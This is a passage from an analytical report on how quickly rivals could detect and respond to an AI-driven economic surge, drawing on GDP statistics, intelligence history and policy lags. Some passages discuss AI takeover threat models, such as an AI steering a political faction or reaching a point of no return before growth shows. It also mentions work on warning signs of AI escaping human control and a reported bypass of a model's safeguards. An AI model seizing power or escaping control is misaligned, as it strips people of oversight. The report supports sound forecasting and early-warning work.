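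This example assumes that normal American growth is 2.2% a year and that quarterly figures scatter around it by about two points, roughly as they have since the start of 2025. The analyst is looking for a lasting rise of four points, to 6.2%. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the formula simplifies, and each release changes the score by x − 4.2, where x is the reported growth rate in percent. A limit of about 4.6 keeps false alarms at least 25 years (100 quarters) apart on average. Growth of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 adds 0.1 to the score.

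Gary Lorden, an American mathematician, proved in 1971 that no procedure can do much better than Page's when false alarms have to be rare. The average delay, counted in releases and in the worst case, is about

delay ≈ log(γ)/I

where γ is the tolerated time between false alarms, also counted in releases, and I is the information in each release. For a rise of δ points with a scatter of σ points, I = δ²/(2σ²). Doubling the rise therefore quadruples the information. The formula is exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and at one in 100 quarters it overstates the delay for small changes. The last column of the table uses a correction by the statistician David Siegmund.

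| Lasting rise in annual growth | Information per release | Releases needed, Lorden's formula | Releases needed, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.125 | 37 | 15 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 points | 2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 points | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Noise therefore makes a modest change hard to notice. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they regard 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years. If American growth rose to 4.5% and stayed there, an analyst would need about five releases, or more than a year, to be confident of it. One quarter at 4.3% isn't enough to establish a lasting rise, and *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) already shows a real-time estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter.

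Explosive growth would be far easier to recognise. Suppose output is flat until 1 January and then doubles every 12 months. The first quarter's average would be 9% above the previous quarter's, so BEA would report growth of 42% at an annual rate. On the scale above, that single release would add about 38 to a score that needs to reach 4.6. The 42% understates the true rate of 100% because the surge had only just begun when the quarter started, but the second quarter's figure would show the full 100%. One release would therefore be enough to detect the surge, and a second would give the doubling time. In monthly data, the same surge would appear as growth of about 6% a month, far more than the 0.24 points by which the Federal Reserve revises its first monthly estimate on average.

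Lorden's formula also implies that requiring fewer false alarms delays detection only slightly. The delay grows with the logarithm of the tolerated time between false alarms, so an analyst who accepts one false alarm in 250 years instead of 25 needs about one more release to detect a four-point rise.

A surge that starts in a small sector falls between these cases, because its effect on growth builds up from near zero. With a six-month doubling time, the sector's contribution grows by 41% each quarter, so each release holds twice as much information as the one before. Together, all the releases so far hold about twice as much as the latest one. The total information reaches 4.6 when the sector adds about 4.3 points to annual growth, or a little over one point a quarter. This is almost exactly the threshold in the masking calculation, so its figure of 28 months is a fair estimate of when the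 surge would become detectable in GDP.

These results assume that the noise follows a bell curve, and large shocks break that assumption. In the first quarter of 2021, China reported growth of 18.9% from a year earlier, a pace at which output would double in four years. This was a rebound from the lockdowns of early 2020, and output had not grown at all since the previous quarter. Analysts who remember that episode will want a second release to confirm even a very large jump.

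The theory also depends on honest figures. China's National Bureau of Statistics revises its growth rates very little. Its *Announcement of the National Bureau of Statistics on the Final Verification* (2025) left growth in 2024 at 5.0%, the same as the first figure, which was largely estimated. Revisions to the level of GDP can be larger. The bureau raised GDP for 2023 by 2.7% a year later, partly because of an economic census and partly because it changed how it values housing (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2024). Small revisions are weak evidence of accuracy. *Measurement Muddle*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, finds no consensus on how fast China's economy really grows and describes a long-standing concern that officials inflate the figures. A country with surging growth would have the opposite motive, to understate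 it, and statistical theory cannot recover growth that a government leaves out of its figures.

### Falling prices and missing workers

Even honest and timely GDP figures could misstate a surge, because GDP adds up different goods by their prices, and an industrial explosion would make some prices collapse. Suppose an economy produces ordinary goods worth 90 and robots worth 10. Robot production then rises tenfold while the price of a robot falls by 90%, and nothing else changes. Total spending is still 100, and the measured growth in output depends on whether robots are valued at the old price or the new one.

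| Prices used to add up output | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| Each year's own prices | 0% |
| New prices for both years | 10% |
| Prices updated in many small steps ("chained") | 26% |
| Old prices for both years | 90% |

All four answers are arithmetically correct. At old prices, the new robots count as 100 and the total is 190. At new prices, the old robots were worth only 1, so output rises from 91 to 100. Chaining weights robots by their current share of spending at each step, which stays at a tenth, so output grows by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26.

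Of the two countries that matter most, the United States chains its estimates, while China's National Bureau of Statistics uses 2025 prices for every year from 2026 to 2030. In principle, the same surge could therefore look more than three times as large in the Chinese accounts as in the American ones, although much would depend on how finely each office separates robots from other machinery. Under chaining, even a ten-thousandfold rise in robot output, with prices falling to match, would raise GDP by a factor of only 2.5. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports a similar worry from the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics.

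Some series would even fall while output rose. When statisticians cannot count a product, they often infer its output from hours worked. The American Gear Manufacturers Association used to supply the Federal Reserve with data on gear shipments, but it discontinued its report, and since 2022 the official index for gears has been based on production workers' hours alone. The same has been true of the index for ball and roller bearings since 2017. If a gear factory replaced its workers with robots and tripled its output, its contribution to the index would fall. Every robot needs gears and bearings, so these are among the series a rival would most want to watch. A full census of manufacturers would eventually correct the error, but the Federal Reserve did not incorporate the 2022 census until November 2025.

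China's first estimates have a related weakness. Where data are missing, its statisticians extrapolate from indicators such as sales, using the relationships that held in earlier years. Full automation would change many of those relationships.

### Whether GDP would rise before it mattered

Whether GDP would rise early enough to be useful is a separate question from how quickly the statistics would show the rise. The dispute over it began among researchers trying to define a "slow" AI takeoff. In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would stand out in the first or second GDP release. In a slow takeoff, extraordinary growth would therefore be visible well before output doubles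 in a year.

History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for periods in which world output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. This history is only mildly reassuring, because the ancient estimates are sparse and no recorded doubling took close to as little as one year.

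The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. If AI's part of the economy starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it has no visible effect on the total until shortly before it dominates. A commenter replies with a calculation in which AI can replace human labour completely, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which, together with ordinary growth, more than doubled the total. This takeoff narrowly passes the test, but it would fail if AI output grew much faster than threefold a year.

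The commenter gives a 40–50% chance that takeoff will be fast by this definition, up from 30% earlier, but expects most such cases to be close to the boundary. People and machines may be more productive together than apart, which would slow the takeoff by bringing gains forward. Computers and factories would also slow it, because they cannot multiply as quickly as software improves. Takeoff would be faster if most AI systems worked on improving AI, which few people do. Another commenter thinks people and machines will complement each other too little to matter.

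Output that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months, so the sector in the masking example, which doubles every six months, fails Christiano's test. Its growth is still visible in GDP beforehand. In the three years before total output first doubles within a year, the sector adds about 2%, 9% and 33% to the total. That year of doubling begins 26 months after the quarter in which the sector first adds a full percentage point. With a three-month doubling time, the gap is only about eight months. Failing the test therefore means less warning in GDP, and the amount of warning depends mainly on the doubling time.

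The test uses world output, but a rival should apply it to the surging country alone, because a country that produces a quarter of the world's output could double its output in a year and raise the world total by only 25%.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raises a deeper objection in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this and faster GDP growth, but perhaps through different capabilities, and each after its own lag. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the capabilities and the lags should match. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could well come years before faster GDP growth, though he accepts that it could also come years after.

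Cost is one reason for the gap. To speed up a whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, while a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be enough to steer a political faction. Raising output also takes time, because it requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Seizing power can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. The gap could also arise if superpowers in a kind of cold war kept their best AI research to themselves, preventing growth that would otherwise have been possible.

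Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo rightly warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The conquests took two centuries, and a 150-year lag between power and growth is weak evidence of how long the lag would be in an economy where machines design and build other machines.

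One reply to Kokotajlo is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably cause at least one kind of irreversible change. Defenders of GDP can respond that AI would also shorten the time needed to develop and sell new products, so each generation of AI would affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. Neither side has data that would settle whether growth or irreversible change would come first. Kokotajlo answers the complaint that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure by saying that a definition should capture what matters, even if that makes it less precise. Kokotajlo does accept the suggestion that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a better guide than GDP. Share prices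 are available without a publication delay, but they reflect hopes as well as facts.

Whether a rival government would see a warning in GDP depends on where the decisive advantage came from. If it came from secret AI research, cyberattacks or political manipulation, there might never be one. Statisticians value most government services at what they cost, so a military AI that did the work of a million analysts would add little more to GDP than the cost of its computers and electricity. If the advantage came from producing more weapons and machines than anyone else, production would have to rise first, and the best place to look would be physical output rather than GDP. Machinery and metals grow first in Binder's model, so monthly figures for them should rise well before GDP does, provided the surging country measures output by counting goods rather than workers and publishes the results.

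## How long intelligence collection and assessment take

If a surging country stopped publishing or falsified its figures for machinery and metals, its rivals would have to estimate its output from photographs, intercepted messages, informants and trade data. Governments have confirmed single events abroad, such as a weapons test, within a month, but they have needed far longer to measure a rise in production or work out what a secret building was for.

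### Five steps and their durations

Intelligence work has five steps. An agency directs a sensor or source at a target, the sensor or source collects information, specialists make the raw material readable, analysts work out what it means, and the agencies agree on an assessment that leaders will believe.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nearly all the delay came from collecting the images. American U-2 spy planes had been crossing Cuba about twice a month. On 10 September, fearing that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would shoot one down, officials split the next flight into four short ones, two outside Cuban airspace and two over small parts of the centre and east. Bad weather added to the delay because the CIA cancelled a flight whenever forecasters expected more than 25% cloud cover. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) dates the arrival of recognisable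 missile equipment near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, to 17–18 September, but a U-2 did not photograph the site until 14 October. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history by NGA, the US agency that analyses satellite images, records that the film reached the interpreters just before 10 a.m. on 15 October. They found the missiles that day.

Satellites have since shortened the wait for a picture. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over a given place about every five days, and the American company Planet photographs most of the world's land roughly once a day, though neither shows as much detail as a military satellite. Cloud lengthens both intervals, and frequent pictures help little until someone knows where to look. In 2009, researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security tried to date the start of construction at Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant near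 Qom. A commercial image from June 2006 showed no construction and one from June 2007 did, so Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, could only place the start between those two months.

Analysis took longer in 1949, when the evidence of the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August, was a trace of radioactive dust over the Pacific. An American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught some in its filters on 3 September, according to declassified documents collected by Burr (2009). Six days later the CIA's director told President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" but could not yet identify its cause, as Foreign Policy recounts. Natural events had caused the detection system's previous 111 alerts, so scientists had good reason to check this one. Laboratories analysed the samples, British planes gathered more, the US Navy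 tested rainwater, and a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer reviewed the findings. The Air Force was sure by 19–22 September.

That was just over three weeks after the explosion, but the Air Force had been preparing for two years. It was assigned to build a detection system in September 1947 and did not have one running routinely until the spring of 1949. A test a year earlier could well have gone unnoticed.

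### Agreeing on an assessment

The time agencies need to reach agreement varies most. The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' guide *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior officer sets out the questions and circulates them for comment, and a lead drafter writes the text. Experts from up to 17 agencies and departments comment on the draft and meet to debate it. The CIA checks the reliability of the sources, and the agencies' senior representatives approve the final version. The guide gives rough drafting times of two to three weeks on the fast track, four to eight weeks on the normal track, and at least two months on the long track.

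People who do the work recall it taking longer. An analyst from the Department of Energy told the Senate that an estimate normally takes four to six months. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took 17 months, partly because new intelligence arrived in June of that year and forced a late review. It found that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, so the agencies formally recognised the halt about four years after it happened.

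The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons took three weeks. Senators had asked for it in September, during the debate over going to war, and the last thorough assessment was from December 2000. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records analysts' complaints about the pace. One had no time to challenge a claim about drones. Others wished the estimate had said "we judge" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons instead of stating it as fact. But most thought their main conclusions would have been the same with more time, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws. The analysts had taken much of the text from earlier reports and had assumed from the start that Iraq had such weapons. They also had few sources inside the country after UN inspectors left in 1998.

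Three weeks is therefore a realistic time for agencies to restate what they already believe. An industrial explosion would contradict those beliefs, so the Iran estimate is a better guide to how long agencies would take to assess one. But leaders do not have to wait for a formal estimate. George Tenet, the CIA director in 2002, told senators that he saw the president six mornings a week. A strong enough photograph can persuade a government in one meeting.

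### Having the data and believing it

An agency can hold the right data for months without drawing the right conclusion. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter attributed the surprise of 1941 to this problem. American intelligence had plenty of signals of a coming Japanese attack, but they were mixed in with many more reports that pointed elsewhere, and they stood out only in hindsight. Allied analysts estimating German arms production had the same trouble. According to Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), they could find a report to support any rate of output for any factory, so they settled on whatever seemed reasonable.

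An intelligence estimate can still seem reasonable after events have made it wrong. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet nuclear test, a CIA office repeated the standing estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. On 19 September 1962, a day or two after the missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, the American agencies reaffirmed their view that the Soviet Union would not risk placing missiles in Cuba. The CIA's director, John McCone, had been warning of offensive missiles since 10 August, but others in the government attributed his warnings to his fierce anti-communism, and he spent most of September on honeymoon in France.

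Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, give four common reasons for such failures: the other side deceives, observers assume that the event cannot happen, leaders are busy with something else, or agencies do not share what they know. (They put the 1949 error at five years or more, but the estimate they cite implies just under four.) In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts blames leaders more than analysts, because those in authority "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He also sees analysis and decision as shaping each other, so the detection lag and the decision lag are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In 1962, for example, the officials who would have to act on the evidence also restricted the flights.

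In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab attack on Israel to argue that leaders who wait for certainty may wait too long. According to War on the Rocks, American and Israeli agencies had intelligence about Arab military activity before the 1973 attack but still judged that no attack would come. Disbelief could be an even greater obstacle to recognizing an economic surge. Armies have often attacked without warning, but no large modern economy has ever doubled in a year, so an analyst who saw figures implying that one had would sensibly look for a mistake first.

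### Five dated cases

The table gives the intervals for five cases in which the dates are reasonably clear.

| Case | Activity begins | First sign or first study | Confident assessment | From beginning to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test | 29 August 1949 | 3 September 1949 | 19–22 September 1949 | 3 weeks |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | 17–18 September 1962 | 14 October 1962 (photograph) | 15 October 1962 | 4 weeks |
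| German tyre production in wartime | 1939 | Early 1943 | October 1943 | About 4 years |
| Syrian reactor | Probably 2001 | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years |
| Iranian plant at Fordow | June 2006 to June 2007 | Undated | 2009 | 1½ to 3¼ years |

The German case is the closest to an industrial surge. By one postwar estimate, German munitions output rose from $6 billion in 1941 to $17 billion in 1944 at constant prices, a doubling time of two years. The Allies made their early estimates by extrapolating from prewar figures or working backwards from the size of the German army, and many had the wrong order of magnitude.

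The analysts who did better used serial numbers. If a factory numbers its tyres consecutively, the difference between the numbers on tyres from two dates is the output between those dates. German makers stamped each tyre with a number and a two-letter date code, which hid the tyre's age from buyers. The codes were simple. Phoenix, for example, used the twelve letters of "Fonix Hamburg" for the months. American analysts used about 1,400 tyres from aircraft shot down over Britain and dumps captured in North Africa. They worked out the monthly output of five makers, which together produced over 70% of German tyres. The whole first sample was only about 0.3% of the tyres Germany had made.

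The study began in early 1943 and led to a first report that October. By July 1944, the analysts had used more than 11,000 tyres to cover 98% of the industry. Building a reliable method thus took about nine months and extending it took another nine, even though both governments were at war and badly wanted the answer. Tanks were harder, because the Germans left gaps in the numbering whenever they changed a design.

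Estimates for other products remained weak. A British wartime paper, *Effect of the Allied Bombing Offensive in Weakening German Resistance to "Overlord"*, calls its figures for German aircraft output in April and May 1944 "entirely tentative". It suggests that factories delivered more operational aircraft in April than in March, despite the bombing. According to the newspaper report *Germany's Economic Position*, the US Foreign Economic Administration publicly acknowledged in July 1944 that German munitions output had risen in 1943, but expected it to decline in the coming months. Output for the whole of 1944 was about a quarter higher than in 1943. Public statements in wartime are partly propaganda, so this one shows only that the Americans knew about the rise by July 1944 at the latest.

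The Allies also learned from captured equipment, which a rival in peacetime would not have. Exported robots could serve the same purpose, since they also carry serial numbers, but a country undergoing an industrial explosion might keep most of its robots at home.

In Syria, concealment delayed detection. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials had noticed unexplained contacts between Syrians and North Korean nuclear officials by about 2001. They judged in 2003 that the contacts were probably nuclear-related, and in 2005 they learned which region of Syria was involved. They then searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, with thin walls and a false roof that hid the shape of a reactor, and it had no visible cooling system or power lines. The officials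 confirmed that it was a reactor in spring 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs from inside. By then it was within months of completion.

Who supplies the evidence also affects whether leaders believe it. The head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, briefed the White House on the reactor in April 2007. According to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013), American agencies were reluctant, after Iraq, to support another military operation based mainly on intelligence.

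The Americans were looking for a secret Iranian enrichment plant before they found Fordow. They reasoned that Iran could not make weapons-grade uranium at its known plant while inspectors were there, so the obvious alternative was to build another. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had watched the site for several years while they built an "irrefutable" case. According to *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, they became more confident that it was an enrichment plant only in 2009. An official briefing paper, *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, adds that agreeing a firmer judgment with other countries "has taken time". Iran and the United States still disagree about when construction began. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, reports that Iran says the second half of 2007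 and the United States says 2006.

Famous cases are a biased sample. *Uncertain Oracle*, a US Army history, explains that agencies keep their successes secret so that an enemy cannot copy or counter them. War Room, the US Army War College's journal, notes that successes are far more numerous than failures but attract less attention. This makes typical detection look slower than it is. Programmes that nobody ever detected are also missing from the sample, which makes detection look faster. Syria and Iran were hiding single buildings, whereas an economy that doubled in a year would need new mines, power plants and factories in many places. A rival would notice some of these quickly but would take longer to establish how much they produced.

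### Chips and models

Recent AI cases show the same gap between noticing a product and measuring its production. On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without announcing what chip it contained. Within a week, the Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found an advanced 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. American export controls aimed to prevent SMIC from making such chips. On 19 September the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress that there was no evidence China could make them at scale. Outsiders could identify the chip by buying one phone, but they could not learn from it how many chips SMIC could make, or at what cost.

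The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download, so outsiders could test it the same day. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Langan Riekhof and Lin call DeepSeek a "strategic shock" to American policymakers, because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. The evidence against that assumption had been public since 26 December 2024, when DeepSeek released the model underlying R1 with a technical report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 appeared. Policymakers had learned the main facts long before then, so the delay shows how slow a formal evaluation can be but gives little indication of when the government first knew.

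Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months anyone judging the company by its public models was judging an older generation. During such a gap, a company could use the unreleased model to write software, design chips or run a factory. Satellites can show the size of a data centre and its power supply, but not what the model inside can do, just as they could not show what was inside the Syrian building. For a rival without a source in the company, the detection lag is the time between completion and release plus the time its own tests take. Spies, leaks and boasts by executives can shorten that lag, but not reliably.

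Governments have begun to treat advanced AI as a development they need early warning of. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment calls AI a "defining technology", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that the agency was preparing for artificial general intelligence, although its arrival date was "still unclear". The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that strategic awareness of frontier AI varies widely among European governments.

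Some researchers want to agree in advance on what to look for. Participants at a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 discussed which signs might mark a shift to more general and autonomous AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a standard intelligence method called indications and warning, in which analysts list the behaviour that would suggest a threat and then watch for documented examples. The paper applies the method to AI systems that escape human control, but a rival could draw up a similar list for an industrial explosion, such as large orders for precision gears or factories that use more power while employing fewer people. A list would save time at the first step, because agencies would already know where to point their sensors.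 It would also make the evidence easier to believe, since analysts would have agreed beforehand on what it meant. Software might speed up the later steps, according to *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025) from SCSP, an American think tank.

### A range for the detection lag

A detection lag of two weeks to two months is defensible for a single visible event, such as a weapons test, a new chip or the opening of a giant factory. The lower figure allows about a day to take and interpret a picture, and two weeks for a fast-track assessment. The upper figure allows a week for collection and the full eight weeks of the normal track. Both visible events in the table, the atomic test and the missiles in Cuba, fall inside the range. The range assumes a suitable sensor is already in place.

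A gradual rise in output takes longer because analysts have to compare estimates from different dates, and every estimate has an error. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the first is too low by that factor and the second too high, output appears to have grown by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 when it has not grown at all. To rule this out, analysts have to wait until output really has grown that much. The wait is

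T × log₂(2.25) = 1.17 × T

where T is the doubling time. If analysts use the same method each time, much of the error is the same in both estimates and cancels out, so growth by a factor of 1.5 might be enough. The wait is then 0.58 × T.

| Doubling time | Wait for growth by a factor of 1.5 | Wait for growth by a factor of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 14 months |
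| 6 months | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 3.5 months |

The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration. If the estimates had independent errors of a factor of ten, which some early estimates of German production may have approached, comparing them could not prove that output had grown until it had grown a hundredfold.

For doubling times of six to twelve months, the wait is between 3.5 and 14 months. Agreeing on an assessment adds one to six months, judging by the normal track for an NIE and the longer process the analyst recalled. A rival that also had to develop a method could need another nine months, as the tyre analysts did. These figures support a detection lag of roughly six months to two years for a gradual rise in output. The lag could be longer if concealment succeeds, or shorter if the rival has a well-placed informant.

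If output doubles every six months, the surging country's output would grow by 5% to 26% during the detection lag for a visible event, but by a factor of 2 to 16 during the lag for a gradual rise. Only part of the longer lag counts towards the total delay, L, because L starts at the first detectable sign. The months when growth is too small to stand out from the errors mostly come before that sign. Developing a method and agreeing on an assessment come after it and add one to fifteen months to L.

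## How long governments take to decide and act

Once a rival government believes that another country's economy is surging, it has to choose a response and carry it out. Governments have taken anywhere from just over a week to more than a decade to do both. The time depends largely on whether the response uses ships, laws and factories that already exist.

### Recognition, decision and implementation

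Economists have studied these delays since the 1940s. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman distinguished the time before a government recognises that it needs to act (the recognition lag), the time it then takes to act (the decision lag), and the time before the action has an effect (the implementation lag). The recognition lag corresponds to a rival's detection lag.

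The response to the American recession that began in December 2007 had long lags at two of the three stages. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce it until 1 December 2008. President Obama signed a large stimulus act eleven weeks later, on 17 February 2009, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the act's effect on output peaked in the first half of 2010. But governments can act before a recession is officially recognized. Congress had approved tax rebates in February 2008, and the first payments went out that April.

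Friedman worried that a stimulus might arrive after the economy had recovered and push it in the wrong direction. But a surge continues in the same direction while the rival prepares, so a late response is still the right kind but probably too small. If the response has to be proportional to the surging country's output, the rival has to allow for growth during both lags. If deciding takes three months and implementation takes nine, an economy that doubles every six months grows fourfold in that time. A government that ordered enough drones to match the output in its latest assessment would receive a quarter of what it needed.

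### Responses within days

Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, two days after a U-2 photographed them, according to History Vault's *The 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that all the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, while other advisers favoured stern warnings. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine", a word he chose because a blockade implied a state of war. His proclamation, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), put the quarantine into force at 2 p.m. Greenwich time on 24 October. Kennedy took six days to decide, and the quarantine began less than two days later.

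Earlier preparation saved time. On 3 October, before anyone had photographed the missiles, Kennedy signed a joint resolution of Congress supporting the use of arms against a Soviet military build-up in Cuba. He also consulted a small group and largely bypassed the departments that normally shape foreign policy. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, most American forces worldwide received the order to raise their alert an hour before Kennedy's speech.

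The quarantine worked quickly but only partially. Some ships turned back on 24 and 25 October, but work continued on the missile sites already in Cuba. By 26 October Kennedy was telling advisers that only an attack seemed likely to remove the missiles. The United States had raised its forces to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below nuclear war, and on 27 October a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day, after Kennedy had offered to guarantee that he would not invade Cuba and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. A rival that blockaded a surging country would likewise stop deliveries but leave existing factories running.

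In June 2026 the US government acted faster still, against an American company's product. Anthropic released its AI model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

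The government acted because of a reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the danger and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that access began to return the next day. The reversal could mean that the order was hasty or that the two sides resolved a real problem.

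The government could act quickly for two reasons. The company was within the government's jurisdiction and could stop the product by withdrawing access to its own computers. The government had also worked with Anthropic to test the safeguards in the weeks before release, so it did not start from nothing on 9 June. A rival could not give such an order to the surging country's companies, but the surging country could use one to cut its rivals off from its best AI within a day.

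### Responses within months

Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor took one night, after months of deliberation. The head of Mossad briefed the White House in April 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building early on 6 September. Israel first tried to persuade the United States to attack. American officials considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force, according to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*. The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* cites a television report that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert ordered the strike as soon as President Bush told him the Americans would not attack. Bush gave that answer in July, so Israel spent more than half of the five months seeking an American solution.

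The United States and Israel shared intelligence but reached different decisions. American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found the other parts such a programme would need. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and did not wait for that evidence. It also faced a deadline, because by early August the reactor looked complete from outside and American officials thought it could start at any time, although testing would probably take weeks or months. Explosive industrial growth might never present such a deadline, because no single month of it would look like the last chance to act.

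The strike carried a risk of war. American officials kept what they knew from the public until April 2008, partly because they feared that disclosure would pressure Syria to retaliate. Syria did not retaliate, but it was a weak state and had lost only one building. An automated economy's capacity would be spread over thousands of sites, and the country that owned them might have nuclear weapons.

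Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines, shows how quickly a government can build something when it treats a problem as an emergency. The Department of Defense's timeline, *Coronavirus* (2021), begins with a $456 million award to Johnson & Johnson on 30 March 2020, two months after the United States declared a public health emergency. The White House announced the full programme on 15 May. Moderna and Pfizer began their large final trials on 27 July, and regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December. The first Americans outside trials received it three days later, seven months after the White House announcement.

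The programme saved time by running stages in parallel. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government took on much of the financial risk. Some companies relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. Companies still had to follow trial participants for about two months after vaccination, a period that more funding could not shorten.

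Producing enough vaccine doses took longer than producing the first ones. The goal was 300 million, but companies had released only 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. Factories were scarce, and some manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. By then the government had committed about $13 billion, given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts and sent army engineers to help expand factories. A rival that rushed to build robots or chips would probably face the same shortages, especially if the fast-growing country was buying the same machine tools.

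### Export controls and the year it took to repair them

A government can put an export control into force within days and then discover that it does not work as intended. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the rules took effect in stages over the next two weeks. They covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its leading chip with connections just slow enough to fall outside the rules. A more powerful model, the H800, followed in March 2023. On 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after announcing the original rules, the department announced revised rules that closed this gap.

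DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which the year's delay let it buy legally. Without them, it might have found another way to train a competitive model.

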